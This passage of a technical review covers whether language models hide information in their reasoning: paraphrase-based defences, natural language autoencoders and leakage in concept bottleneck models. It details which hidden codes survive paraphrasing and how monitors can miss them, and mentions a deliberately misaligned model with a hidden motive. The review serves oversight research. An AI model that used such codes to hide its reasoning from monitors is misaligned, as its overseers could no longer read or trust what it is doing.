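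Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed close to the original on almost all of the eight tasks. But on seven of them, accuracy with and without written reasoning differed by less than 5 percentage points, so paraphrasing could remove little benefit. AQuA was the only task where accuracy had much room to fall.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a stronger test from 2025, on a model that depended heavily on its reasoning. The researchers took 10,000 correct solutions to math problems, with their reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the reasoning, instructing it to follow certain style rules. They then trained two copies of Claude 3.7's base model, which had not gone through reinforcement learning, one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases.

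Both copies then wrote their own reasoning on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, without a paraphraser. If the original texts had relied on a code in their wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have had trouble learning to reason as well as the other copy. The two copies had very similar accuracy in a sample of 1,500. Weaker base models did much worse overall, but their accuracy also depended little on which texts they had learned from.

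Two controls indicate that the reasoning itself mattered. Copies trained to leave the reasoning empty, or to count from 1 to 3,000 instead, did badly. Reasoning added more than 50 percentage points, so this test had far more room to detect a loss than the 2023 test.

The results were worse when the paraphraser worked on the reasoning in separate chunks, especially for small models. There are simpler explanations than chunked paraphrasing destroying more of a hidden code, though that is possible. The chunked texts were less consistent in style, which makes them harder to learn from. They also hadn't gone through a filter that removed about a tenth of paraphrases for being more than 25% longer or shorter than the original. Some were plainly damaged. In one, the paraphraser left a placeholder in the sentence "This doesn't help with X."

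Even the ordinary paraphrases changed the meaning as well as the wording. In one solution, the model correctly found the answer, −2, and then paused to double-check. At that point, the paraphrase read "This is wrong." The trained copy did well despite such errors, which suggests that its performance did not depend on fine details of the original text.

Anthropic also deleted words at random. Removing 5% of the words slightly lowered the accuracy of one weaker model, and removing 20% lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for the original texts and the paraphrases. If the originals contained a fragile code, deleting words from them should have lowered accuracy more than deleting words from the paraphrases. But Anthropic calls the evidence ambiguous, because models have trouble imitating badly damaged text of any kind.

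### What the Claude result can establish

The test measures whether a new model can learn to reason equally well from reworded text, which is slightly different from whether the original Claude relied on its own wording. Anwar and colleagues point out that the base model might fail to learn a code from limited examples. Both copies would then do equally well even if the original model had been using one. This is a realistic concern, given how slowly Schulz and colleagues' models learned steganographic reasoning from correct examples. The test can also wrongly suggest a code if the paraphraser drops useful steps or writes in a style that is harder to learn.

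A more direct test would paraphrase Claude's reasoning while it works, as the defence does, and see whether its answers get worse. Anthropic explored this and found that merely asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, so a further loss under paraphrasing would be hard to attribute to a code. One could first train the model to work with its reasoning being paraphrased, but it might then learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

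The experiment also covered only mathematics, and the model had a generous limit on the length of its reasoning. With a tighter limit, the model would gain more from packing information into its wording. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has since used the same kind of test to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model.

### A paraphraser that translates the code

A paraphraser might translate a code instead of destroying it. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when the next step needs an equation, and a bulleted list when it doesn't. A paraphraser that always swaps the two list types changes the text but preserves the one bit of information it carries about the next step. A model trained on the paraphrases could learn the reversed code with no loss of accuracy.

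When a reader raised this objection to the Claude experiment, its author replied that a paraphraser can also standardise or randomise the format. A paraphraser that always uses bullets, or chooses a format by tossing a coin, removes the bit completely. Partial randomness removes some of it. If the paraphraser chooses the format at random for one list in five and keeps the original format for the rest, it will change the format of one list in ten, which leaves 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. The Claude paraphrases showed a fair amount of standardisation and some random variation, though the author agreed that it was unclear how much of a code they would remove.

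He therefore estimated the most that encoded reasoning could contribute. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the links between wording and meaning, the total contribution should be no more than about five times the observed loss. He put this limit at around 7 percentage points, which implies an observed loss of about 1.4 points. Even 7 points would be a small part of the 50 or more that reasoning added. He said a loss of about 5 points in a new model would worry him a great deal, because most of its reasoning might then be encoded.

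The estimate assumes that damage to a code lowers accuracy in proportion. But a code that repeats each message several times could lose a fifth of its signals without losing accuracy. Multiplying that loss by five would still give zero, so the estimate would not detect the code. With 1,500 attempts per copy, sampling error could also shift the difference between two accuracies by up to about 3.6 points either way, which is more than the measured loss.

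Anwar and colleagues tested directly how much a paraphraser removes. They returned to the loan task, this time training a Qwen model to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary with a code they had chosen. They adapted a mild instruction for the paraphraser from the one in the Claude experiment, and wrote a more aggressive one that told it to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the decision matched the hidden nationality for codes in layout or wording, where 50% is chance:

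| Code for the two nationalities | Original text | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the code that used active and passive voice. Its instructions to preserve the text's structure help explain why the codes in headings and lists survived. The assumption that paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of the links would be wrong for a code like the one in the headings. The Claude experiment used a different paraphraser on a different kind of text, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they make its result less reassuring.

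The 38% in the aggressive column is the lowest accuracy in the table, but it is below chance, so a decoder that reversed every decision would be right 62% of the time. The paraphraser probably tended to swap the two words, which partly reverses the hidden message instead of erasing it.

The same problem affects Roger and Greenblatt's capacity figures. For example, their decoder for the opening-sentence code picked whichever of the 16 original openings was most similar to the paraphrased one. A decoder that had learned how the paraphraser rewrites each opening might have recovered more. The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore applies only to the decoders they tried, and the paraphrased text may have contained more information.

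A paraphraser that translates code words into plain language, like the one Anwar and colleagues trained, can be useful as a defence. But it would give a false result if used to test for hidden content. Performance would stay the same after paraphrasing, suggesting that there had been no code, when in fact the paraphraser had deciphered it.

### The cost of rewriting harder

The aggressive paraphraser removed more of the codes by changing more of the text, and some of those changes altered facts. A language model compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases and rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the aggressive one. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

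Anwar and colleagues checked the effect of paraphrasing on 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden code. Overall accuracy on the loan decisions fell only from 69% to 66%, but it rose from 71% to 74% for applicants who should be accepted and fell from 67% to 59% for those who should be rejected. The paraphrases had lost or blurred details, such as high expenses, that count against an applicant. If a model does worse after paraphrasing, the cause could therefore be the removal of a hidden code or the loss of ordinary information.

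### Choices that a paraphraser cannot remake

Roger and Greenblatt expect some hidden content to survive because a trusted paraphraser has to be weaker than the model it checks. Sometimes the paraphraser can see that a choice might hide a message but has no good alternative. For example, a large prime number in cryptographic software could carry many bits, and a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another prime to replace it. Similarly, when a model chooses an example to explain an abstract idea, the paraphraser may not know enough to think of another.

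Paraphrasing can also leave hidden content in place when the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to change it safely. For example, two lines of a program may work equally well in either order, so their order can carry one bit of hidden information. A paraphraser that doesn't understand the rest of the program can't be sure that swapping the lines is harmless, so a cautious one will leave them as they are.

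Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising a model for choices that are hard to paraphrase. A judge could mark down an answer for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, or for using a prime number that doesn't come from a common software library. Coding rules could fix the order of lines where it is optional. This approach moves work from the paraphraser to the people who write the rules, and it suits programming better than poetry, where unusual choices are often deliberate.

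Such rules help less when the code lies in the meaning. In Schulz and colleagues' knapsack problems, for instance, the packings carried the code, and they would be the same in any wording. A loan summary can likewise signal nationality through the facts it mentions or how favourably it interprets them. Anwar and colleagues found in 2026 that codes carried by meaning survived even aggressive paraphrasing almost intact. A perfect paraphraser would preserve every such code, because it would keep the meaning.

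## What happens when text is trained to carry as much information as possible?

The text can stay readable, but many of its statements may be false, because training rewards it for being useful to another model, not for being true. The clearest example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a language model's hidden states, or activations, in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method.

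An NLA consists of a verbaliser, which describes a single activation in words, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from those words. The text is a stricter bottleneck than an ordinary chain of thought because the reconstructor has no access to the activation or to the text that the original model was reading.

Anthropic developed the method and uses it to look for information that a model represents but does not put in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated investigator with an NLA found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model.

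### The round trip

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the verbaliser's prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and applies a learned affine map to its last hidden state.

Write h for the activation, scaled to length 1, z for the description and AR(z) for the rebuilt vector. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector,

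L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

where E averages over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbaliser samples for them. Each training step updates both parts:

- The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes the description as input and the original activation as the target, and moves its weights one step in the direction that reduces the squared distance.
- The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its weights affect the loss only through the words it samples. In the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation. Each earns a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely.

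The two updates run in parallel on the same descriptions, and each treats the other part as fixed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage of supervised training, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The score grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training added about the same amount.

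### Why the pair could invent a code

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The two parts also train together, as CycleGAN's two networks did, and start as copies of one network, so they may share associations that a human reader lacks. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs began to produce garbled text even as the FVE rose.

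The verbaliser can also do well by quoting the source text. The reconstructor contains the same early layers as the model under study, so it can compute a similar vector from the same words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw such quotations, but the NLA could not copy whole texts, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much an NLA could rely on quoting the source text. They trained a version whose verbaliser receives the activations at 12 consecutive tokens and has to convey the last one. Its longest quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. A separate reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the source text reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. Most of the score could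 therefore come from a quotation, which gives a reader no information about the model's state beyond what is in the source text. Bazzani and Mossing did not find this to be a major problem in their other tests.

### What the summaries and the penalty do

The supervised stage, or warm start, gives the verbaliser and the reconstructor a common language before optimisation begins. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one, which in practice produces a kind of summary. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation from the summary. The summaries are short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persists through later training.

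A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from this style. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. It measures the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for the relative entropy in Cachin's definition of steganography.

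The penalty is harder to evade than Cachin's warden because it compares the probabilities for the same activation. Suppose the verbaliser learned during training to use the code that hides a coin toss in two openings, but to encode a fact that is true of half the activations instead of the toss. A warden who saw only the texts would detect nothing. But if the choice of opening did not depend on the activation at the end of the warm start, the penalty would average 0.11 bits, which is exactly how much the opening would now reveal about the activation.

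However, the penalty does not distinguish a code from a new, plain statement, since both change the probabilities. It also discourages change without preventing it. With the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing used, training would still favor a code that improves the reconstruction by more than the weighted penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an NLA would probably develop a hidden code with enough training, although they have not seen this in their runs.

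### Do the descriptions hide anything?

To look for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each caused only a small drop in FVE. The drop did not grow during training, whereas one would expect it to grow if the two parts were gradually developing a code.

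Two other changes to the description caused substantial drops, which may have grown late in training. One rewrote it to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count either result as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information that anyone could read. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography.

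The French translation is the most informative of these tests, because few codes based on English word choice or sentence structure would survive it. But translation preserves the description's facts and their order. Shuffling changes the order but also preserves the facts, so a code based on which details the verbaliser includes would survive both tests.

The average FVE can also miss a small message, because it weights information by how much it helps rebuild the vector. A single important bit, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, might barely change the score. Training for reconstruction would do little to make the verbaliser encode such a bit, but the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so auditors may worry about other tendencies it has inherited from that model.

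In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separately tested a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and found that paraphrasing its descriptions barely changed the vectors rebuilt from them. Denamganaï had expected to find a private dialect. A model that had not trained with the NLA paraphrased its descriptions of 60 conversations. The test measured how far each rebuilt vector moved, from 0% for no movement to 100% for as far as it would move if the description were of another conversation. The median paraphrase scored 2.1%. The reconstructor still matched 91.7% of descriptions to the right activation out of 40, the same as before paraphrasing.

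Scrambling the word order of a description did more damage, 15.2%. Denamganaï infers that any convention the two parts share concerns word order, not word choice. But scrambled English is harder for any reader to understand, so the loss need not involve a private convention.

About 5% of the paraphrases scored above 25%, although a judge considered their meaning unchanged, and they can't be identified from their text. Some of these descriptions may contain a code, or the paraphraser may have lost something that the judge missed. The paraphraser was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it might have preserved patterns it shares with the NLA that a less closely related model would have erased.

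Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more direct evidence that the reconstructor responds to the plain meaning of the words. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of Claude's activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's original activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it instead of "rabbit".

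The word "mouse" in the edited text might itself have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude had to give an odd number but could see from its instructions that even numbers were rewarded, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, the resulting change to the activation made odd answers more frequent, even though the edit mentioned no answer. A reconstructor that ignored the text's visible meaning would not produce such predictable effects.

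### False details

A description can contain false statements even if it has no hidden codes. Researchers call this confabulation. It differs from hidden content, which gives the reconstructor information that a person can't see. In one of Anthropic's examples, the source text was the couplet about the rabbit, but the description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the couplet.

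Errors of this kind are common. Even for the Opus 4.6 NLA, a judge found that the source text supported only 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

False claims can still help the reconstructor. One description said that a text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a Korean chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that one. The claim misleads a reader but points the reconstructor to roughly the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false ones related to the text, then unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor doesn't reliably distinguish true claims from false ones.

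Denamganaï tested this by changing one claim at a time, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The reconstructor came closer to the activation with the original description than with the altered one in 60.2% of comparisons, and the margin of error included 50%. When the alternative described a different conversation, the original gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. On average, changing a claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim raised it by 1.78 degrees.

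The 60.2% may understate how sensitive the reconstructor is to truth. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but NLAs often get details wrong. If the original claim was already false, the test compares two false statements, and even a reconstructor that was perfectly sensitive to truth would not be expected to favor the original.

Claims about the source text can at least be checked against it. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims that explain what a model is doing. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, the second claim could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse. Auditors care most about claims like the second, and the deletion experiment did not test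 any.

### Can training make the descriptions more truthful?

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy. A language model judge read the source text and four possible continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9 on the claims it could check. When they used the reward throughout training, it reduced the number of false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, an advertisement for a Korean language event became an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they used it only for 50 extra steps at the end, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them.

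Training longer on reconstruction alone does not reliably fix the problem. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written and how a model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops information useful to an auditor to make room for information that helps more in rebuilding the vector.

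### Starting from false summaries

Another group of researchers asked how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used in the warm start. They altered those summaries, which Claude had written, and trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code but only a fifth of the documents.

In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, then stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up part of the description's 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

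In a third version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. They compared the resulting NLA with one that had normal summaries, and had a language model judge the claims in 1,000 descriptions:

| Measure | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
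| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning removed material that didn't help the reconstructor, but it did not remove false claims. The two NLAs ended with nearly the same FVE, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. The Opus 4.6 NLA is far more truthful than either, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

The researchers offer two explanations for how the reconstructor could rebuild an activation from nearly worthless statements. The first is that the descriptions may contain a few true elements that account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the source text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that the false statements may vary with the source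 text in a regular way that the reconstructor has learned to decode. A reader who took the words at face value would not find this code.

The high score from the final paragraph favors the simpler explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a code also contributes. Altering the false statements while keeping the quoted word would help separate the two explanations. The study also used only one small, fairly old model, and its most truthful NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

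### A paraphraser inside the training loop

One reader of Anthropic's paper worried that an NLA could hide a model's dangerous goal in something as small as an unnecessary adjective. The reader proposed passing every description through one or more unrelated paraphrasers before it reaches the reconstructor during training. The verbaliser would then get no reward for using a code that paraphrasing destroys.

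Adding a paraphraser would fit the existing method easily. The verbaliser learns only from a reward, so training would not need gradients through the paraphraser, and the reconstructor could train on the paraphrased text. The reader expected the extra computation to be modest compared with training two language models. It would still not be trivial, because a standard run by Bazzani and Mossing samples 2,048 descriptions in each of 500 steps, and the paraphraser would have to rewrite all of them, about a million in total.

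The proposal included no experiment. Neither Bazzani and Mossing nor Denamganaï tested it in their later NLA studies, and Denamganaï paraphrased only finished descriptions.

The reader also acknowledged a drawback of the test. Once an NLA has been trained to score well after paraphrasing, a good score is no longer evidence that it has no code, because training may have favored codes carried by the meaning of the text. The reader thought such codes were unlikely to survive several different paraphrasers. But a faithful paraphraser would preserve the false claim about the Korean chronicle, along with all the information the reconstructor can get from it about the subject of the text.

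## Can a limit on capacity prevent leakage?

A limit on capacity restricts how much information can leak, but it cannot prevent leakage by itself, because a short message can reveal the label. Naming one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. The 112 yes-or-no concepts in the bird models can hold 112 bits if each passes on only a 0 or a 1. That is far fewer bits than soft values could hold, but still almost 15 times the number needed to identify the species.

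Using fewer concepts does not solve the problem, because any limit tight enough to stop an arbitrary code from identifying the species also stops the concepts from identifying it when used as intended. Eight binary concepts have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Seven have only 128, too few to distinguish all 200 species, whether the concepts carry their intended meanings or an arbitrary code.

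A code in hard values can also cause very few visible errors. Suppose the first bit of a two-bit message records whether the wing and beak values agree, and the second records whether the beak and tail values agree. Changing the wing value alters only the first bit, changing the tail value alters only the second, and changing the beak value alters both. A concept predictor can therefore send any of the four messages by getting at most one of the three concepts wrong.

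Hamming codes, a standard tool for correcting errors in digital messages, extend this trick to larger groups. Fifteen concepts can carry four bits with at most one wrong value, so 30 concepts can carry eight bits, enough to identify the species, with at most two wrong values. If the other concepts were correct, the model would get at least 110 of 112 right, or 98.2%. Koh and colleagues' bird models made more errors than that. A model may never learn such a code in training, but high accuracy on hard concepts does not rule it out.

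### Meaningless concepts that predict well

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether hard concepts need any human meaning to be useful. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random plane through the space of pixel values. The concept is true for images on one side of the plane and false for those on the other. A network then had to predict from these concepts whether the digit was even:

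| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

One binary concept has enough capacity to record whether a digit is even, but a random one reveals little about the digit's parity. Many random concepts together reveal more because each one narrows down where an image lies, and images of the same digit tend to lie close together.

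The way the researchers drew the planes suggests a more specific explanation. Every pixel had a positive weight, so each concept roughly indicated whether the image contained more than a certain amount of ink. Together, 100 of these hard values measure the amount of ink quite finely, much as one soft value would, which helps distinguish digits because a 1 usually has less ink than a 0.

This can happen without leakage, since each value can mean exactly what it is defined to mean. But it shows that good predictions from hard concepts are not evidence that the concepts' names explain the label.

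The problem is worse for models that take their concept values from CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. Each concept's value is a real number that measures the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. Wang and Paschke (2026) state in *Concept Flow Models* that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the image vectors, it can probably still do so using random concepts, provided the number of concepts grows in proportion to the vectors' dimension d.

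With at least d random concept vectors, the concept values almost always preserve all the information in the image vector. If z is the image vector and C is the matrix whose rows are the concept vectors, the concept values are s = Cz. Because its rows are random, C almost always has rank d, so it has a left inverse C⁺ and z = C⁺s. A classifier that computes Wz from the image vector can therefore get the same scores by computing WC⁺s from the concept values.

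Wang and Paschke tested this with phrases of one to five random dictionary words and image vectors of length 512. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, 64 random phrases gave 89.8% accuracy and 512 phrases gave 92.6%. A classifier using the image vectors directly reached about 94.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 1,000 random phrases gave 72.8%, while two models with carefully chosen concepts scored 72.9% and 73.1%, so the meaning of the concepts made almost no difference to accuracy.

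### The cost of hard concepts

The hard concept models of Havasi and colleagues rely on both limited capacity and independent training. With independent training, the label loss doesn't push the concept predictor to encode extra information about the label in its outputs. The label predictor learns from true concept values, so it is never trained on such a code.

To classify a picture, the model samples many sets of 0s and 1s from its concept probabilities, predicts the label from each set and averages the results. The average still depends on the exact probabilities, so the 112-bit limit applies to each sample but not strictly to the final prediction. The independent training protects against leakage here. If the model gives crows a probability of 0.91 for black wings and ravens 0.97, it samples "black wings" slightly more often for ravens. But the label predictor learned that both birds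 have black wings, so it still divides its prediction evenly between them.

Hard models lose accuracy when the concepts leave out relevant information or when the model predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, with equal probability. A standard hard model gives each concept a probability of one half and samples them independently. A quarter of its samples have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither, so half of its label predictions are based on impossible combinations of concepts.

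The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts in sequence, using the picture and the concepts already sampled:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · … · p(c_K|x,c₁,…,c_{K−1}).

If the model samples fur first, it can then give scales a probability of zero. Every value is still a 0 or a 1, but the values are now consistent with each other.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained all these designs on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs:

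| Model | Bird accuracy | Animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Soft, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% |

Predicting the concepts in sequence recovered about 43% of the hard model's loss on the birds and 84% on the animals. Both hard models got 95.6% of individual bird concepts right, so the improvement probably came from more plausible combinations of concepts. The autoregressive model was also more accurate than the soft joint model on both datasets, so designers can get some of the accuracy they gain from soft values without using them.

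The remaining loss can be much larger when the concepts carry little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues built such a case from 3dshapes, the dataset of computer-drawn objects. An ordinary concept model predicted an object's shape with 100% accuracy, but the autoregressive model reached only 29.7%, because shape was not among the concepts and the model had no way to pass it through.

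### Limiting each value to its own concept

A penalty can limit what a soft value contains without forcing it to be 0 or 1. Almudévar and colleagues take this approach in Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which aim to make each value z_j contain only information about its own concept c_j. Training maximises

log q(y|z) + β Σ_j log q(c_j|z_j) − γ Σ_j D(p(z_j|x), q(z_j|c_j)).

The first two terms reward correct labels and concepts, as in joint training. In the last term, D is the relative entropy between the distribution of z_j that the network produces from the picture and the distribution that a small extra component predicts from the true concept alone. If the two always match, the picture has no influence on z_j beyond the concept.

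The average of this term equals the leaked information, I(Z_j;X|C_j), plus a non-negative quantity that measures how badly the extra component predicts z_j. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the leakage, and computing it doesn't require estimating the leakage itself.

The network computes a number m_j for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the relative entropy, which here is a squared distance, (m_j − target)²/2. Intervention is also simple, because the user inserts the target value.

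The noise matters as much as the squared distance. In the cat and dog example, the label predictor could make up for a narrower gap between fur and tail by multiplying it by a larger number. That doesn't help when the noise has a fixed size, because multiplying the gap multiplies the noise too. If the wing value is 3.1 for crows and 2.9 for ravens, the penalty is only 0.005 nats, but a label predictor that sees the noisy value identifies the bird correctly just 54% of the time.

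If the picture determines every concept, the extra information about the label cannot exceed the penalty. That information cannot lower the label loss by more than its own amount, so once γ reaches 1, leakage adds at least as much to the total loss as it removes, apart from a small effect of the noise. The penalty also covers codes spread across several concepts, such as the one for a bird's sex in the wing and beak values, because each value that moves away from its target increases the penalty.

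Real photographs often leave it uncertain whether a concept is present, and some information then gets through. If the concept is present with probability p given the picture, the number that minimises the average squared distance is 3(2p − 1), which is 2.46 for a probability of 0.91 and 2.82 for 0.97. The penalty alone would therefore still lead the network to pass on its confidence, though the noise makes small differences hard to detect.

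To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept set. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the model's values removed for someone who already knew the true concepts. MPI3D is another dataset of simple objects, and the low and high penalties refer to different values of γ:

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: no penalty | Low | High | Label accuracy: no penalty | Low | High |
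|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The strongest penalty removed the withheld information completely on the two simple datasets. On CIFAR-10 it removed only about a twentieth and lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied photographs.

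The 3dshapes result with a low penalty is less reassuring than the 2.5% suggests. The model still predicted the shape perfectly, whereas models with hard concepts reached only about 30%, so its values must have contained the shape. The leakage measure missed this because it covered only the withheld attributes, and the shape was the label.

The penalty worked better on attributes irrelevant to the label, such as the orientation of the objects in 3dshapes. An ordinary concept model's values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, and even the weakest penalty reduced this to zero. Keeping such information doesn't help the model predict the label, so a small penalty is enough to eliminate it.

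Concept accuracy barely changed. On the bird data, it was 96.3% without the penalty and 95.8% with the strongest one. Interventions also worked better, and models with low or medium penalties generally did best when a user corrected only some of the concepts. But the ordinary models had no noise, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the noise alone.

If the measured penalty is 0.01 nats, at most 0.01 nats leak on average over the data used to measure it. Training encourages a low penalty but doesn't guarantee one, and a designer who wants higher accuracy can choose a smaller γ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest recovering the lost accuracy by adding a variable for the missing information. That variable would be a side channel of the kind that Espinosa Zarlenga defends as benign.

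### A penalty on the total

Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise all the information that the concept values contain about the picture. Let Z be the features from which the network computes its concept values Ĉ. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ).

The first term ties the concepts to the features, and in practice it becomes the usual loss on annotated concepts. The second rewards concepts that predict the label. The third penalises the total information from the picture, which includes each concept's intended meaning as well as anything that leaks:

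I(X;Ĉ_j) = I(C_j;Ĉ_j) + I(X;Ĉ_j|C_j).

Almudévar and colleagues penalize only the last term of this sum. A penalty on the total is the same for a wing value that encodes the wings as for one that encodes the beak, if each contains one bit, so distinguishing them depends on the loss on annotated concepts.

The objective can even reward leakage. Each leaked bit about the label raises I(Ĉ;Y) by one bit and the penalty by β bits. Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5, so the gain is twice the penalty. The penalty discourages only information that helps with neither the concepts nor the label.

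They derived two practical versions. One estimates I(X;Ĉ) during training and adds β times the estimate to the ordinary concept and label losses. The other replaces the information terms with bounds, which leaves the label loss plus

(1 − β) × (concept loss − concept entropy).

In this second version, β only reduces the weight of the concept terms, and the loss no longer measures I(X;Ĉ). The entropy term also made training unstable until the researchers stopped its gradient from reaching the network that computes the features.

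Both versions usually improved accuracy on the birds. They raised the soft joint model from 70.8% to about 72.7%, the independent hard model from 64.4% to about 69%, and the autoregressive model from 76.1% to between 77.4% and 77.7%. The results on the animals were mixed, and the autoregressive model lost 0.5 to 0.8 points.

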